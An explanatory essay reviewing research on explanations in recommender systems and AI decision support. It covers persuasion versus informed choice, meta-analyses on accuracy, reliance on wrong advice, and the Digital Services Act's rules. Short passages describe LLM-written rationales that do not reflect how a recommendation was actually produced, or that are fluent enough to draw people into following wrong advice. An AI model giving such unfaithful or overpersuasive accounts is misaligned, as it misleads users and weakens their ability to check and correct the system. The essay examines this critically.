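Tintarev and Masthoff's *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* distinguishes seven purposes an explanation might serve. The table adds an example of how pursuing each one can interfere with another.

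| Aim | What the explanation should do | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works | Trust falls if the workings look crude. |
| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong | Checking and correcting take time, which costs efficiency. |
| Trust | Increase confidence in the system | Confidence can outrun accuracy, which costs effectiveness. |
| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | Mentioning drawbacks makes an item less persuasive. |
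| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | Users take items that they later regret. |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | A short text leaves out features that matter to some users. |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use | A text people enjoy may mislead them about the item. |

An effective explanation need not be transparent. Tintarev and Masthoff's example is "It is a funny comedy", which may help someone choose a film even if the system picked it only because similar viewers liked it. Balog and Radlinski (2020), in *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, call this a justification and reserve "explanation" for an accurate account of what produced the suggestion. The difference may not matter much to someone choosing a film, but it matters more to a viewer who wants to know which entry in her history to delete.

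### Helping people choose, or selling to them

A shop earns money when an explanation persuades a customer to buy something, whether or not she ends up liking it. In *Explaining Recommendations* (2005), Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney proposed a way to distinguish explanations that promote an item from those that help the customer judge it. A person rates an item after reading only the explanation, then tries the item and rates it again. If she gives a book 6 out of 7 beforehand and 3 afterwards, the explanation has promoted the book. If both ratings are 3, the explanation has helped her judge the book accurately, even though she won't buy it.

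Bilgic and Mooney tested book recommendations using a substitute for reading the books. According to Kunkel's thesis, people who saw explanations based on similarity tended to overestimate the recommended books. An explanation such as "Customers like you enjoyed this" gives people a reason to expect a good book but no information about why they in particular might dislike it.

Tintarev and Masthoff used the same measure to test whether personalised explanations work better. In four experiments, some participants read a description of features they had said they cared about, such as the director or the actors, while others read a description that ignored their preferences. The table shows how much participants liked the explanations, on a seven-point scale, and how far apart their first and second ratings of the item were.

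| Experiment | Liking, generic | Liking, personalised | Error, generic | Error, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, first | 2.50 | 3.09 | 1.14 | 1.40 |
| Films, second | 2.72 | 3.31 | 0.96 | 1.33 |
| Cameras | 2.38 | 3.27 | 1.14 | 1.88 |
| Short films | 3.51 | 3.21 | 1.78 | 1.69 |

In the first three experiments, people preferred the personalised explanations but judged the items less accurately with them. A company that asked its customers which version they liked would have picked the less useful one. However, these participants read online reviews instead of trying the items, and the pattern disappeared in the fourth experiment, where participants watched the films. The films were short and mostly obscure, so the personalised explanations often named actors or directors the participants had never heard of.

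The fourth experiment also exposed weaknesses in the measure. A third group saw only a minimal explanation based on the film's standing on IMDB. Their error was the lowest of all, at 1.09, but they declined to guess how much they would like the film in 28.9% of cases, compared with 7.0% with the generic description. Many who did guess chose the middle of the scale. A first rating of 4 out of 7 can be wrong by at most 3 points, while a 7 can be wrong by 6, so an explanation that leaves people with no opinion may score well.

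A small average error can also be misleading. With the generic descriptions, people's first ratings were on average only 0.08 points lower than their second, but the typical error was 1.78 points. The average was small because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. An explanation can therefore avoid overselling on average and still tell a given viewer rather little.

But some explanation was better than none. Participants declined to rate the film in 35.6% of cases when they saw only its title, and in 15.9% after they read an explanation of any kind.

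Balog and Radlinski's results at first seem to show much less conflict among the seven goals. Crowd workers recommended films to strangers and wrote explanations, each aimed at one goal. Other workers voted for the best explanations, and 107 recipients then rated the ones they received on all seven goals. Ratings for persuasiveness, trust, satisfaction, effectiveness and efficiency were correlated, while those for transparency and scrutability were somewhat less related to the rest.

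However, recipients judged whether a text helped them work out how much they would like a film when they read it, and nobody compared that judgement with what they thought after watching the film. A persuasive text would naturally seem helpful before they watched it. The correlation between persuasiveness and effectiveness therefore doesn't rule out the conflict that Bilgic and Mooney's measure can detect, and it suggests that users may not notice the conflict themselves.

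When recipients judged one film at a time, explanations written to win trust scored 2.76 out of 4 for trust, lower than the 3.25 for explanations written to help the recipient decide. An impersonal plot summary from a search engine scored 3.24. Almost all such differences disappeared when recipients saw three films at once, and each group had only about thirty people.

### Explanations written by people

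Kunkel, Donkers and colleagues (2019), in *Let Me Explain*, compared film recommendations from a recommender system with those from people. Over two weeks, 93 randomly assigned participants received recommendations, 44 from the system and 49 from another participant. Both sources chose from the same 393 films. The system used matrix factorisation and gave a one-line reason, for instance that *Fight Club* was very similar to *Pulp Fiction*. The human advisers looked at ten films the recipient had rated and wrote their own explanations of up to 255 characters. Each recipient twice watched a recommended film and then rated the recommendation, the explanation and their trust in the source.

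People rated the human explanations higher than the system's, at 3.76 out of 5 against 3.23 for the first film and 3.88 against 2.84 for the second. The human explanations varied in thoughtfulness, and one read only "Because it's a good movie". About 37% used similarity, as the system did, but the better ones said what the films had in common. One adviser recommended *Once* because the recipient seemed to like emotional films with melancholic soundtracks.

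The human advisers' recommendations and the system's received about the same ratings. In the researchers' statistical model, the human advisers picked worse films but explained them better, and the two effects cancelled almost exactly. By the model's estimate, ratings of the system's recommendations would rise 13%, from 3.63 to 4.11, if its explanations were as good as the human ones.

The 13% figure was calculated rather than observed in this experiment. Participants rated both the film and the explanation after watching, so a good film may have made the explanation look better in hindsight. Balog and Radlinski found that people gave much higher scores to explanations of films they liked or wanted to watch. Participants in the human group had also acted as advisers themselves, which may have made them more generous.

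Even if the estimate is right, it isn't clear whether the effect is good. An explanation that makes a bad loan recommendation look good does harm, because the borrower still defaults. But if a friendly explanation makes someone enjoy a film more, she has gained something. It harms her only if it leads her to rely on the same source next time and she gets another poor film.

Kunkel reports that people rated the human advisers as more benevolent and more honest than the recommender system, but not significantly more competent. They were still more inclined to follow the human advice. It is unclear how far this carries over to professional decisions, where the stakes are usually higher than in choosing a film.

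Ooge, Kato and Verbert found that explanations raised adolescents' initial trust in a system that recommended learning material. To separate the effect of an explanation's information from the effect of its presence, they advise researchers to include a placebo, a text that looks like an explanation but gives the user no information. If trust rises as much with the placebo, the added transparency can't be the reason.

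That control matters more now that an LLM can write paragraphs like those by Kunkel and colleagues' advisers for every item and user, without access to the ranking. Like an unfaithful credit rationale, such a paragraph could lead a viewer who wants to correct the recommender to change the wrong setting.

### Do the controls work?

Some laboratory systems let people adjust recommendations directly. Kunkel's thesis includes one that spreads about 10,000 films over a map, with similar films close together, and lets users mark their preferences on it. Another shows people their news interests as a treemap, a rectangle divided into areas sized by each interest's importance, and lets them use it to control their recommendations. The treemap made people aware of biases and blind spots in their profiles, and users found the maps exciting.

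Kunkel observes that the experience of using an application can affect how novel its recommendations seem, so people who enjoy a control panel may rate the same list of films more highly. Studies that rely on users' ratings are good at showing whether people feel in control, but researchers have to compare the recommendations themselves to find out whether a control changes what people get.

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study by the non-profit Mozilla, used data from 22,722 volunteers to examine YouTube controls such as "Dislike" and "Not interested". According to Slashdot's summary of the audit, using these controls prevented less than half of the unwanted recommendations for videos like the ones users had rejected.

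Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 participants about how much control they felt they had, and many found the buttons confusing and frustrating. Participants were volunteers, and people with complaints about YouTube may have been more likely to sign up. That could bias the survey, though it explains less convincingly why unwanted videos kept appearing. The audit covers YouTube in 2022, and the platform may have changed its ranking since.

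Correcting a recommender is difficult partly because a button press carries little information. A viewer who rejects a political debate may dislike politics or the channel, or may have seen enough debates for one evening. The software has to infer the reason, and it weighs that one press against perhaps hundreds of hours of viewing that suggest she is interested.

Written requests could remove some of this ambiguity. In December 2025, Instagram began showing users in the United States the topics it had inferred for their short-video feed, and let them type in topics they wanted to see more or less of. This combines a form of explanation with a way to correct it, so a user who sees "politics" on the list can respond immediately. But these requests may not change the feed as intended, because the list may only summarize a far more detailed profile, and editing it might leave much of that profile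 in place. An experiment could test this by comparing users whose requests reach the ranking system with users whose requests, unknown to them, have no effect.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

In the European Union, Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms run by all but the smallest companies to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. The explanation must include the most important criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change the parameters. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, it must let users switch between them at any time, from the part of the screen where the ranked items appear.

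Article 38 also requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option for each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. A familiar option without profiling is a list of the newest posts from accounts the user follows.

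Article 27 requires a global explanation, and Article 38 requires a choice of algorithm. Neither gives a viewer the right to know why a particular video is in her feed. They also set no standard for how well a "not interested" button must work, so a platform could comply with both and still do poorly in an audit like Mozilla's.

Enforcement of the Digital Services Act's rules on recommenders has been modest. In June 2025, the European Commission made binding several commitments by the online marketplace AliExpress, including one to make its recommender more transparent. The Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned X's verification badges, advertising archive and data access for researchers, not its recommender.

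In October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the feed without profiling directly and easily accessible on Facebook and Instagram, and to keep a user's choice of feed after she closes and reopens the app. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, had sued Meta because the apps made that feed hard to find and returned users to the profiled one.

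## Do explanations make people rely on the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong?

Research on recommenders relies heavily on what viewers report, because a film has no correct rating. Whether a loan defaults can be checked, so for decisions like this researchers can count how often people are right with and without an explanation. On average, people who see an explanation with the AI's advice are only slightly more accurate than people who see the advice alone. But as with the hundred loan applications, accuracy can rise slightly even when people follow bad advice more often.

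### What an explanation adds to accuracy

Haag, whose meta-analysis covers 27 articles, needed a common scale, because 70% correct is a good score on one task and a poor one on another. He used an effect size:

effect size = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. Suppose loan officers with AI-only support get 75 applications in 100 right on average, with a standard deviation of 10. About two-thirds of the officers would then score between 65 and 85, and an effect size of 0.5 would mean 5 more correct decisions per hundred. The last column of the table applies this invented standard deviation to Haag's results.

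| Comparison | Effect size (95% interval) | Extra correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no support | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 5.2 |
| Explained AI against AI-only support | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.9 |
| The same, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.5 |
| The same, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) | 2.8 |

The first comparison was between people who had a prediction with an explanation and people who had neither, so the gain of 0.52 includes the effect of the prediction itself. The second comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. Its gain of 0.09 means that the average person who sees explanations would do better than about 54% of the people who don't, where 50% would mean no difference.

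Even that figure may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias on a standard checklist, which covers things like how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they dropped participants afterwards. Weaker studies tended to report larger benefits. Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero. Explanations may still help a little. For a bank that decides 100,000 applications a year, an extra half a correct decision per hundred would mean 500 better decisions, but in the careful studies a gain of that size could still be due to chance.

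Some people in the AI-only groups also saw a confidence score, which may have helped them, so the comparison perhaps slightly understates the benefit of explanations. Five of the 68 comparisons accounted for most of the disagreement between studies. When Haag removed them, the average barely changed, to 0.10, so the small average doesn't seem to be the result of large successes and large failures cancelling out.

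The type of explanation made no clear difference. Feature attributions had an effect size of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. Only the first differs significantly from zero, but that is not a good reason for a designer to choose attributions. The intervals for the other two are wide and both include 0.11, and a direct test found no significant difference between the three. Haag suspects that the effect depends on how well the explanation fits the task. A counterfactual might help an officer advise a refused applicant on how to qualify next year, but be of little use to one who has a minute to sort the file. This is plausible, but his analysis did not test it.

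An earlier, smaller meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), reached almost the same result. It found that people made better decisions with explained AI than without support, but it found no effect of adding explanations to the AI's predictions. Haag thinks its nine articles were too few to detect so small an effect. In his own analysis of three times as many articles, the effect was statistically significant, but not after he excluded the weakest studies.

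### Does the person improve on the AI?

A bank also has to decide whether it needs both the officer and the model. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI support did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). If only the scores mattered, using the stronger of the two alone would have been the better choice on average.

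The result depends heavily on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment that used the same screen, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
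|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who know birds well can probably tell when the AI has made a silly mistake, and they accept its correct answers when they are unsure. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little knowledge to check the AI against, so they are often wrong when they overrule it. The loan officer who gets 70 applications right when the model gets 80 right is in a similar position to the people judging reviews.

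The result also depended on the kind of task. In most of the experiments people chose between fixed options, and there the combination of person and AI performed worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination performed better by 0.19, although that gain on its own could be due to chance.

Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to any of this. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might pay less attention to both and more to how people and AI divide the work. In almost all of the experiments, the AI made a complete recommendation and a person took the final decision. Only three assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance.

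I would not go quite so far on explanations, because the analysis compares experiments that differ in many other ways, and those differences could hide a modest effect. The experiments are also too early to provide much evidence about the fluent rationales that LLMs now write.

### Explanations when nobody learns the right answer

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, blame the poor results on how researchers run their experiments. They reviewed the same set of studies and recorded whether participants had any opportunity to learn. In the typical study, people attended one session, had no practice, and worked through about 30 cases without finding out which of their decisions were correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers included outcome feedback, in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

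In experiments with explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.48). With both explanations and feedback, they did better by an estimated 0.30, but the interval runs from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.48. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

Explanations and feedback on outcomes might work together. Suppose a lending model often misjudges people who have just become self-employed, and its explanations show how much weight it gave to length of employment. A loan officer who learns how the loans turned out will notice after a few dozen cases that the model tends to be wrong when that weight is large, and can then use the explanations to decide which recommendations to doubt. Without that feedback, she would have no reason to treat a large weight as a warning.

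But none of the studies assigned feedback at random. The positive estimate rests on 24 effect sizes, against 148 for explanations without feedback, and the few researchers who chose to give feedback may also have chosen easier tasks or more helpful explanations. The pattern kept its direction when Berger and colleagues included the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, but differences that nobody recorded could still explain it. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations increase synergy only when people can learn from feedback, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. An experiment that randomised both explanations and feedback would test this claim far better than another reanalysis.

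Even if they are right, many workplaces are more like the experiments without feedback. A loan can take years to default, and loan officers never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The bank could at least let them practise on the files of old loans whose outcomes are known.

### More trust is not better calibration

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a weak positive correlation between explainability and trust (0.196 in their table, 0.194 in their text). They call it "moderate" in one place and "weak" in another, but it is weak by the scale they cite. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.04, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

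It is unclear what this correlation measures. Atf and Lewis excluded qualitative studies that lacked the necessary statistics, yet they say that 30 of their 90 studies measured trust by methods such as interviews and observation. The correlation also does not show the direction of the effect, since people who already trust a system may be more inclined to call it understandable.

A larger correlation would not have been a better result. Suppose two-thirds of a bank's applicants are salaried and the rest are self-employed. The model is right on 95% of the salaried applicants and 50% of the self-employed, or 80% overall. The officer believes it is right 80% of the time for both groups. The bank tries two explanations.

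| | Belief about salaried applicants | Belief about self-employed applicants | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| With explanation A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| With explanation B | 95% | 50% | 80% |
| The model's true accuracy | 95% | 50% | 80% |

Explanation A raises the officer's trust by ten points and leaves her overconfident in the model, especially where it is no better than chance. Explanation B makes her trust match the model's accuracy in both groups without changing her average trust. If a study measured success by higher trust, A would count as a success and B as a failure. Atf and Lewis warn against pursuing trust for its own sake and recommend that designers work on making systems trustworthy.

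### How the same behaviour can raise or lower accuracy

Accuracy is a better measure than trust, but it can also hide what explanations do to reliance. If people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, the effect of an explanation on accuracy is:

change in accuracy = a × (change in share of right advice adopted) + b × (change in share of wrong advice resisted)

Here a is the share of cases where only the AI is right at first, and b is the share where only the person is. For the hundred loan applications, where a was 20% and b was 10%, this gives:

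0.20 × 20 − 0.10 × 30 = 4 − 3 = +1 point

Now swap the two shares, so that the officer is the stronger partner, and leave her behaviour exactly as it was:

0.10 × 20 − 0.20 × 30 = 2 − 6 = −4 points

Explanations that only make people follow the AI more often can therefore appear to help in an experiment with a very accurate AI and to harm in one with a poor AI.

In the influential paper *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only where the AI alone was better than both the person and the team. In those studies, anything that made people follow the AI more often would have raised their scores. Bansal, Wu and colleagues instead chose an AI about as accurate as their participants. People with AI support then did better than either the people or the AI alone, but explanations did not add to the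 gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

### Judging car prices with an AI that is wrong half the time

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) investigates why explanations might have this effect. In the experiment, 200 people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Everyone received AI advice, and about half also saw a SHAP attribution. The model was originally right 98% of the time, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to make it wrong in half of the cases. Participants never learned how well they were doing.

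On average, each participant switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.6 times, and from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 1.0 times. Participants therefore made about 0.4 fewer correct decisions out of twelve after seeing the advice, with or without explanations. This is not surprising, since the AI performed no better than chance.

After the twelve tasks, participants rated how transparent the AI seemed, how competent they thought it was, and how far they held it responsible for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues then estimated how these ratings related to switches towards wrong advice. People who found the AI more transparent made fewer such switches, other things being equal. But they also tended to think it more competent and to hold it more responsible, and both of these went with more switches:

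direct link: −0.255

through belief in its competence: +0.211

through responsibility: +0.217

total: +0.173

Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations have two opposing effects. They help people examine the advice, but they also make the AI look competent and let people feel that the decision is not entirely their own. The second effect would explain Bansal and colleagues' result well.

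The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The researchers randomised only the explanation, which had a correlation of 0.105 with switching to wrong advice and 0.039 with switching to right advice. Neither is statistically significant, since with 200 participants a correlation must reach about 0.14. The stronger correlations are all between what people did and what they said about the AI afterwards. People who have just given up their own answer for the AI's may well describe it as competent to make sense of what they did.

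In this paper, the total link between perceived transparency and switching was almost the same for right advice (0.174) and wrong advice (0.173), so people who felt they understood the AI followed it more in both cases. The paper still emphasizes a contrast between right and wrong advice, because the separate links through competence and responsibility were significant only for wrong advice.

In this experiment, belief in the AI's competence had a correlation of 0.774 with perceived transparency but only 0.097 with actually receiving an explanation. Researchers who surveyed people about how well they understood a system and how much they trusted it would find a close connection, but a company that then added explanations to gain trust might be disappointed.

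### Written reasons for rejecting an idea

The experiment in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) was much closer to professional work than the study of car prices on a website. It used real submissions to an MIT Solve competition for projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on whether to advance or reject 48 proposals. Some worked without AI, some saw an LLM's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the experiment, reports that 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were community screeners.

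Evaluators with AI support were 19% more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding rationales increased this compliance, but decisions were no better than with the recommendation alone. Evaluators were more likely to follow a rationale when it was persuasive and when its judgements on the different criteria agreed. This agreement is poor evidence that the recommendation is correct, because one LLM wrote all the judgements and could make them agree regardless of the proposal's quality.

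The researchers' 2025 and 2026 accounts of the experiment differ on whether recommendations with rationales improved decisions. In the 2025 paper, both groups with AI support made better decisions than the group without it. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press article that quotes from the 2026 version, reports that the recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes the result in the same way. It is therefore unclear whether explained advice was better than no advice. In both versions, adding rationales to the recommendations made evaluators more compliant but not more accurate.

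This result suggests that much of the extra compliance produced by rationales went to bad advice. The bare recommendations improved decisions, so the LLM was presumably right more often than not when it disagreed with an evaluator. If rationales had made people somewhat more compliant whether the advice was good or bad, accuracy should have risen, as it did for the loan officer with the good model. It did not, although an experiment of this size could have missed a small gain. Wright's account also points to compliance with bad advice: rationales led evaluators to reject substantially more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced, and to make fewer of what the researchers call "productive overrides", in which a person correctly goes against the AI.

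The panel's opinion does not establish whether a proposal will succeed, and a panel can be wrong about an unusual idea. Lane and colleagues' 2025 paper reports some evidence that rationales may lead evaluators to reject unconventional proposals with high potential. If so, the mistake would be hard to discover, because a rejected project usually does not get the chance to succeed.

*Innovating with Generative AI* concludes that organisations should show evaluators the LLM's recommendation but not its rationale. The experiment gives some support for this in a first screening of many proposals. But a rationale sometimes contains a claim the evaluator can check, such as that a project has no medical partner when page three of the proposal names one. Without the rationale, she sees only the word "reject" and cannot tell that the LLM misread the page.

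## Is an explained AI trusted as a human expert would be?

The evaluators who deferred to an LLM's reasons for rejecting a project might have deferred just as readily to a colleague's. An experiment that only adds or removes an AI's explanation can't show whether this is true. Comparing a real expert with a real AI wouldn't show it either, because their advice would also differ in accuracy and wording. The cleanest way to test this is to give everyone identical advice and vary only whether it is labelled as coming from a human or an AI, so that any difference in their responses must come from the label.

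In a lending version, officers estimate an applicant's risk of default, see a second estimate, and answer again. Researchers tell half of them that a model produced the second estimate and the other half that a senior underwriter did. A common measure of reliance is the weight of advice, which is the shift towards the advice divided by the initial distance from it:

weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

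An officer who starts at 20%, sees an estimate of 40% and moves to 30% has given the advice a weight of (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The measure becomes erratic when the first answer is close to the advice. An officer who starts at 38%, sees the same estimate and ends at 44% has a weight of 3, so researchers usually cap the weight.

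### Radiologists rated the AI lower and followed it anyway

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the stated source of diagnostic advice affects how physicians respond to it. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who also read chest X-rays but have less training in it than radiologists. Each participant saw eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. The suggestion was right for six X-rays and wrong for two, chosen at random. Human experts prepared all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

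Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as coming from AI. The difference among other physicians was smaller and could be due to chance. The label did not significantly affect how often either group reached the right diagnosis, but the accuracy of the advice did. Radiologists performed about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice. From the ratings alone, a hospital might have wrongly concluded that its radiologists were resisting the software.

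The label did not seem to affect how well physicians told good advice from bad, either. Radiologists rated wrong advice about a point lower than right advice, and the gap was similar whether the advice was attributed to an AI or a colleague. Physicians also felt less confident when they had relied on wrong advice, so they had some doubts that they did not act on.

These null results are weaker than they look, because each physician saw only two wrong suggestions, giving about 265 decisions on wrong advice per label. A study needs roughly 400 per label to have a good chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40% in how often physicians follow wrong advice, and a difference that large would matter to a hospital. The physicians also saw the advice along with the X-ray, so nobody can know what they would have decided alone or calculate a weight of advice. About 28% of the radiologists gave a wrong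 diagnosis in both cases where the advice was wrong, but a few of them may have made the same errors without it.

### What happened when the advice came with arrows

In a follow-up study, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) recruited 223 physicians and varied both the label on the advice and whether the advice came with an explanation. Each physician again saw the same label throughout. Half of the X-rays had arrows pointing to the area that had led to the diagnosis.

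Physicians reached the right diagnosis more often with arrows, and also more often with the AI label. In the statistical model, the AI label multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 2.1 without arrows, but by only about 1.2 (2.10 × 0.57) with them. This difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment can't show that the arrows reduced the label's effect, though the estimates might suggest that people treat an explained AI much like an explained human expert.

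A more serious problem is that all the advice was correct. The researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate if the physician agreed with the advice, so someone who clicked "agree" eight times without opening an X-ray would have had a perfect score. The results therefore cannot show whether the arrows and the AI label made physicians more discerning or more compliant, or whether physicians' trust matched the quality of the advice. Gaube and colleagues chose this design to test an ideal case in which the advice almost never fails, and they call for research on explained advice that is wrong.

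According to the abstract of the 2023 paper, physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice. The detailed results don't support this, since the difference was 0.03 points on a seven-point scale, which could easily be due to chance.

The two studies are perhaps most interesting side by side. Both included correct advice without arrows, and physicians rated it as follows.

| Label on the correct advice | 2021, when other advice was wrong | 2023, when all advice was right |
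|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.96 | 5.28 |
| Radiologist | 5.28 | 5.26 |

Physicians who noticed a mistake may have discounted the AI's other advice but not the radiologist's. The evidence is only suggestive because the comparison is between different groups of physicians, studied two years apart, though Gaube and colleagues found no difference in the groups' attitudes to AI that would explain the result.

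### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The idea that people forgive machines less has a longer history. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had seen a forecasting model make mistakes became less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. People in their experiments moved their judgments further towards advice when it was labelled as an algorithm's than when the same advice was labelled as other people's.

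What participants knew about the algorithms explains part of the conflict. Dietvorst's participants turned against a model after seeing it make mistakes, while most of Logg's had no record of the algorithm's errors. Logg and her colleagues also found that appreciation was weaker when the alternative was the person's own judgement, and among people with expertise in the subject.

People's beliefs about the task also matter. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, gave crowdworkers advice on four kinds of question, labelled as coming from either an AI or a person. In both cases, the advice was the average answer of about 50 people, which the researchers sometimes shifted to make it more varied and less accurate. They told all participants that the source was 80% accurate, and asked them whether an AI or the average person would do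 better at the task.

| Task | Expected to do better | Accuracy gain, human label | Accuracy gain, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date a painting | AI (67% of participants) | +7.1 points | +11.8 points |
| Recognise a city | AI (62%) | +3.7 | +6.2 |
| Guess income from census data | AI (66%) | +2.4 | +3.5 |
| Spot sarcasm | People (80%) | +3.3 | +3.3 |

On the first three tasks, participants changed their answers more often when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI. On the sarcasm task, they changed them more often when the advice was labelled as a person's, but this did not improve their accuracy further, probably because more of the advice was wrong. When they used the advice, they shifted their answers towards it by about the same amount under either label.

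Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore describe two steps: a person first decides whether to use the advice, then how much to change their answer. An average weight of advice combines both decisions, so a weight of 0.3 could mean that every officer moved 30% of the way toward the advice, or that 30% of officers adopted it fully and the rest ignored it. A bank that wanted officers to rely more on the advice would need a different approach in each case.

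Beliefs about the task can explain why the same loan officer might follow a model's advice about an applicant's debts but a colleague's advice about whether the applicant's new job will last. Vodrahalli's human label mostly referred to ordinary people, however, so it is a weak stand-in for an expert. The researchers did find similar behaviour among dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a lesion.

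### Comparisons since 2025

Recent studies have extended the label test to chatbots. Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, reports an experiment by Asheley Landrum and colleagues in which 1,502 US adults read fictional health conversations with a registered nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Participants rated the credibility of the advice at 3.53 out of 5 for the nurse, 3.21 for ChatGPT and 3.13 for the AI nurse, so the specialised label did not raise the AI's credibility.

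Whether the advice matched common expectations mattered about as much as who gave it. Intuitive advice scored 3.46 and counterintuitive advice 3.12, although both were medically accurate. The gap widened when the scenario involved chest discomfort, where ignoring correct advice would be most dangerous. These were ratings and stated intentions, which in Gaube's first study poorly predicted what radiologists did. Landrum also cautioned that her study did not test whether people can tell when AI medical advice is right or wrong.

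A label test holds the wording constant, so it cannot show whether people respond to the way experts and AI systems write. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) also varied the style of the advice, and gave each text a true label, a false label or none. Without labels, participants thought the expert-style advice was less likely to mislead them, but that the AI-style advice came from a more knowledgeable source. Their intentions to trust and rely on the two hardly differed, and neither true nor false labels changed that significantly, though these too were only stated intentions.

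### What an expert's explanation may give away

People explaining a judgement may reveal their doubts without meaning to. A senior underwriter who is unsure about an applicant may pause, say "I suppose", or keep returning to one figure that bothers her. PsyPost's *confident gestures fail to mask the uncertainty signaled by speech disfluencies* describes research in which people judged hesitant speakers less knowledgeable, even when their gestures were confident. An LLM's fluent prose may contain no such signs of doubt. Afroogh and colleagues cite a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent rationales from GPT-4 led people to defer even to wrong recommendations.

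In *Explanations*, Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024) tested how hearing a person's explanation affects listeners' answers. They paid speakers to answer 15 financial questions, such as whether actively managed funds earn more after fees, and to record their reasons. Other participants answered the same questions, then saw one speaker's answer, and some also heard the speaker's explanation. They could then change their own answers. Speakers earned more if their listeners ended up right, so they had no reason to bluff.

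When the listener was wrong and the speaker was right, 42.8% of listeners switched without an explanation and 55.8% with one. When the listener was right and the speaker was wrong, the shares were 23.1% and 22.9%. Human explanations therefore helped people adopt right answers but made almost no difference to how often they adopted wrong ones. The 2026 revision of *Explanations* describes the average gain in accuracy more cautiously but keeps this finding.

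The best predictor of whether a listener would copy an answer was the richness of the explanation, meaning how detailed, well organised and fitted to the question it was. Explanations of right answers were much richer, and Graeber and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about 60% of the difference in effect between right and wrong answers. Hesitation was probably not the main reason for the difference, because about 62% of the benefit for right answers remained when participants read a transcript instead of hearing the voice. Telling listeners how confident the speaker claimed to be had no significant effect.

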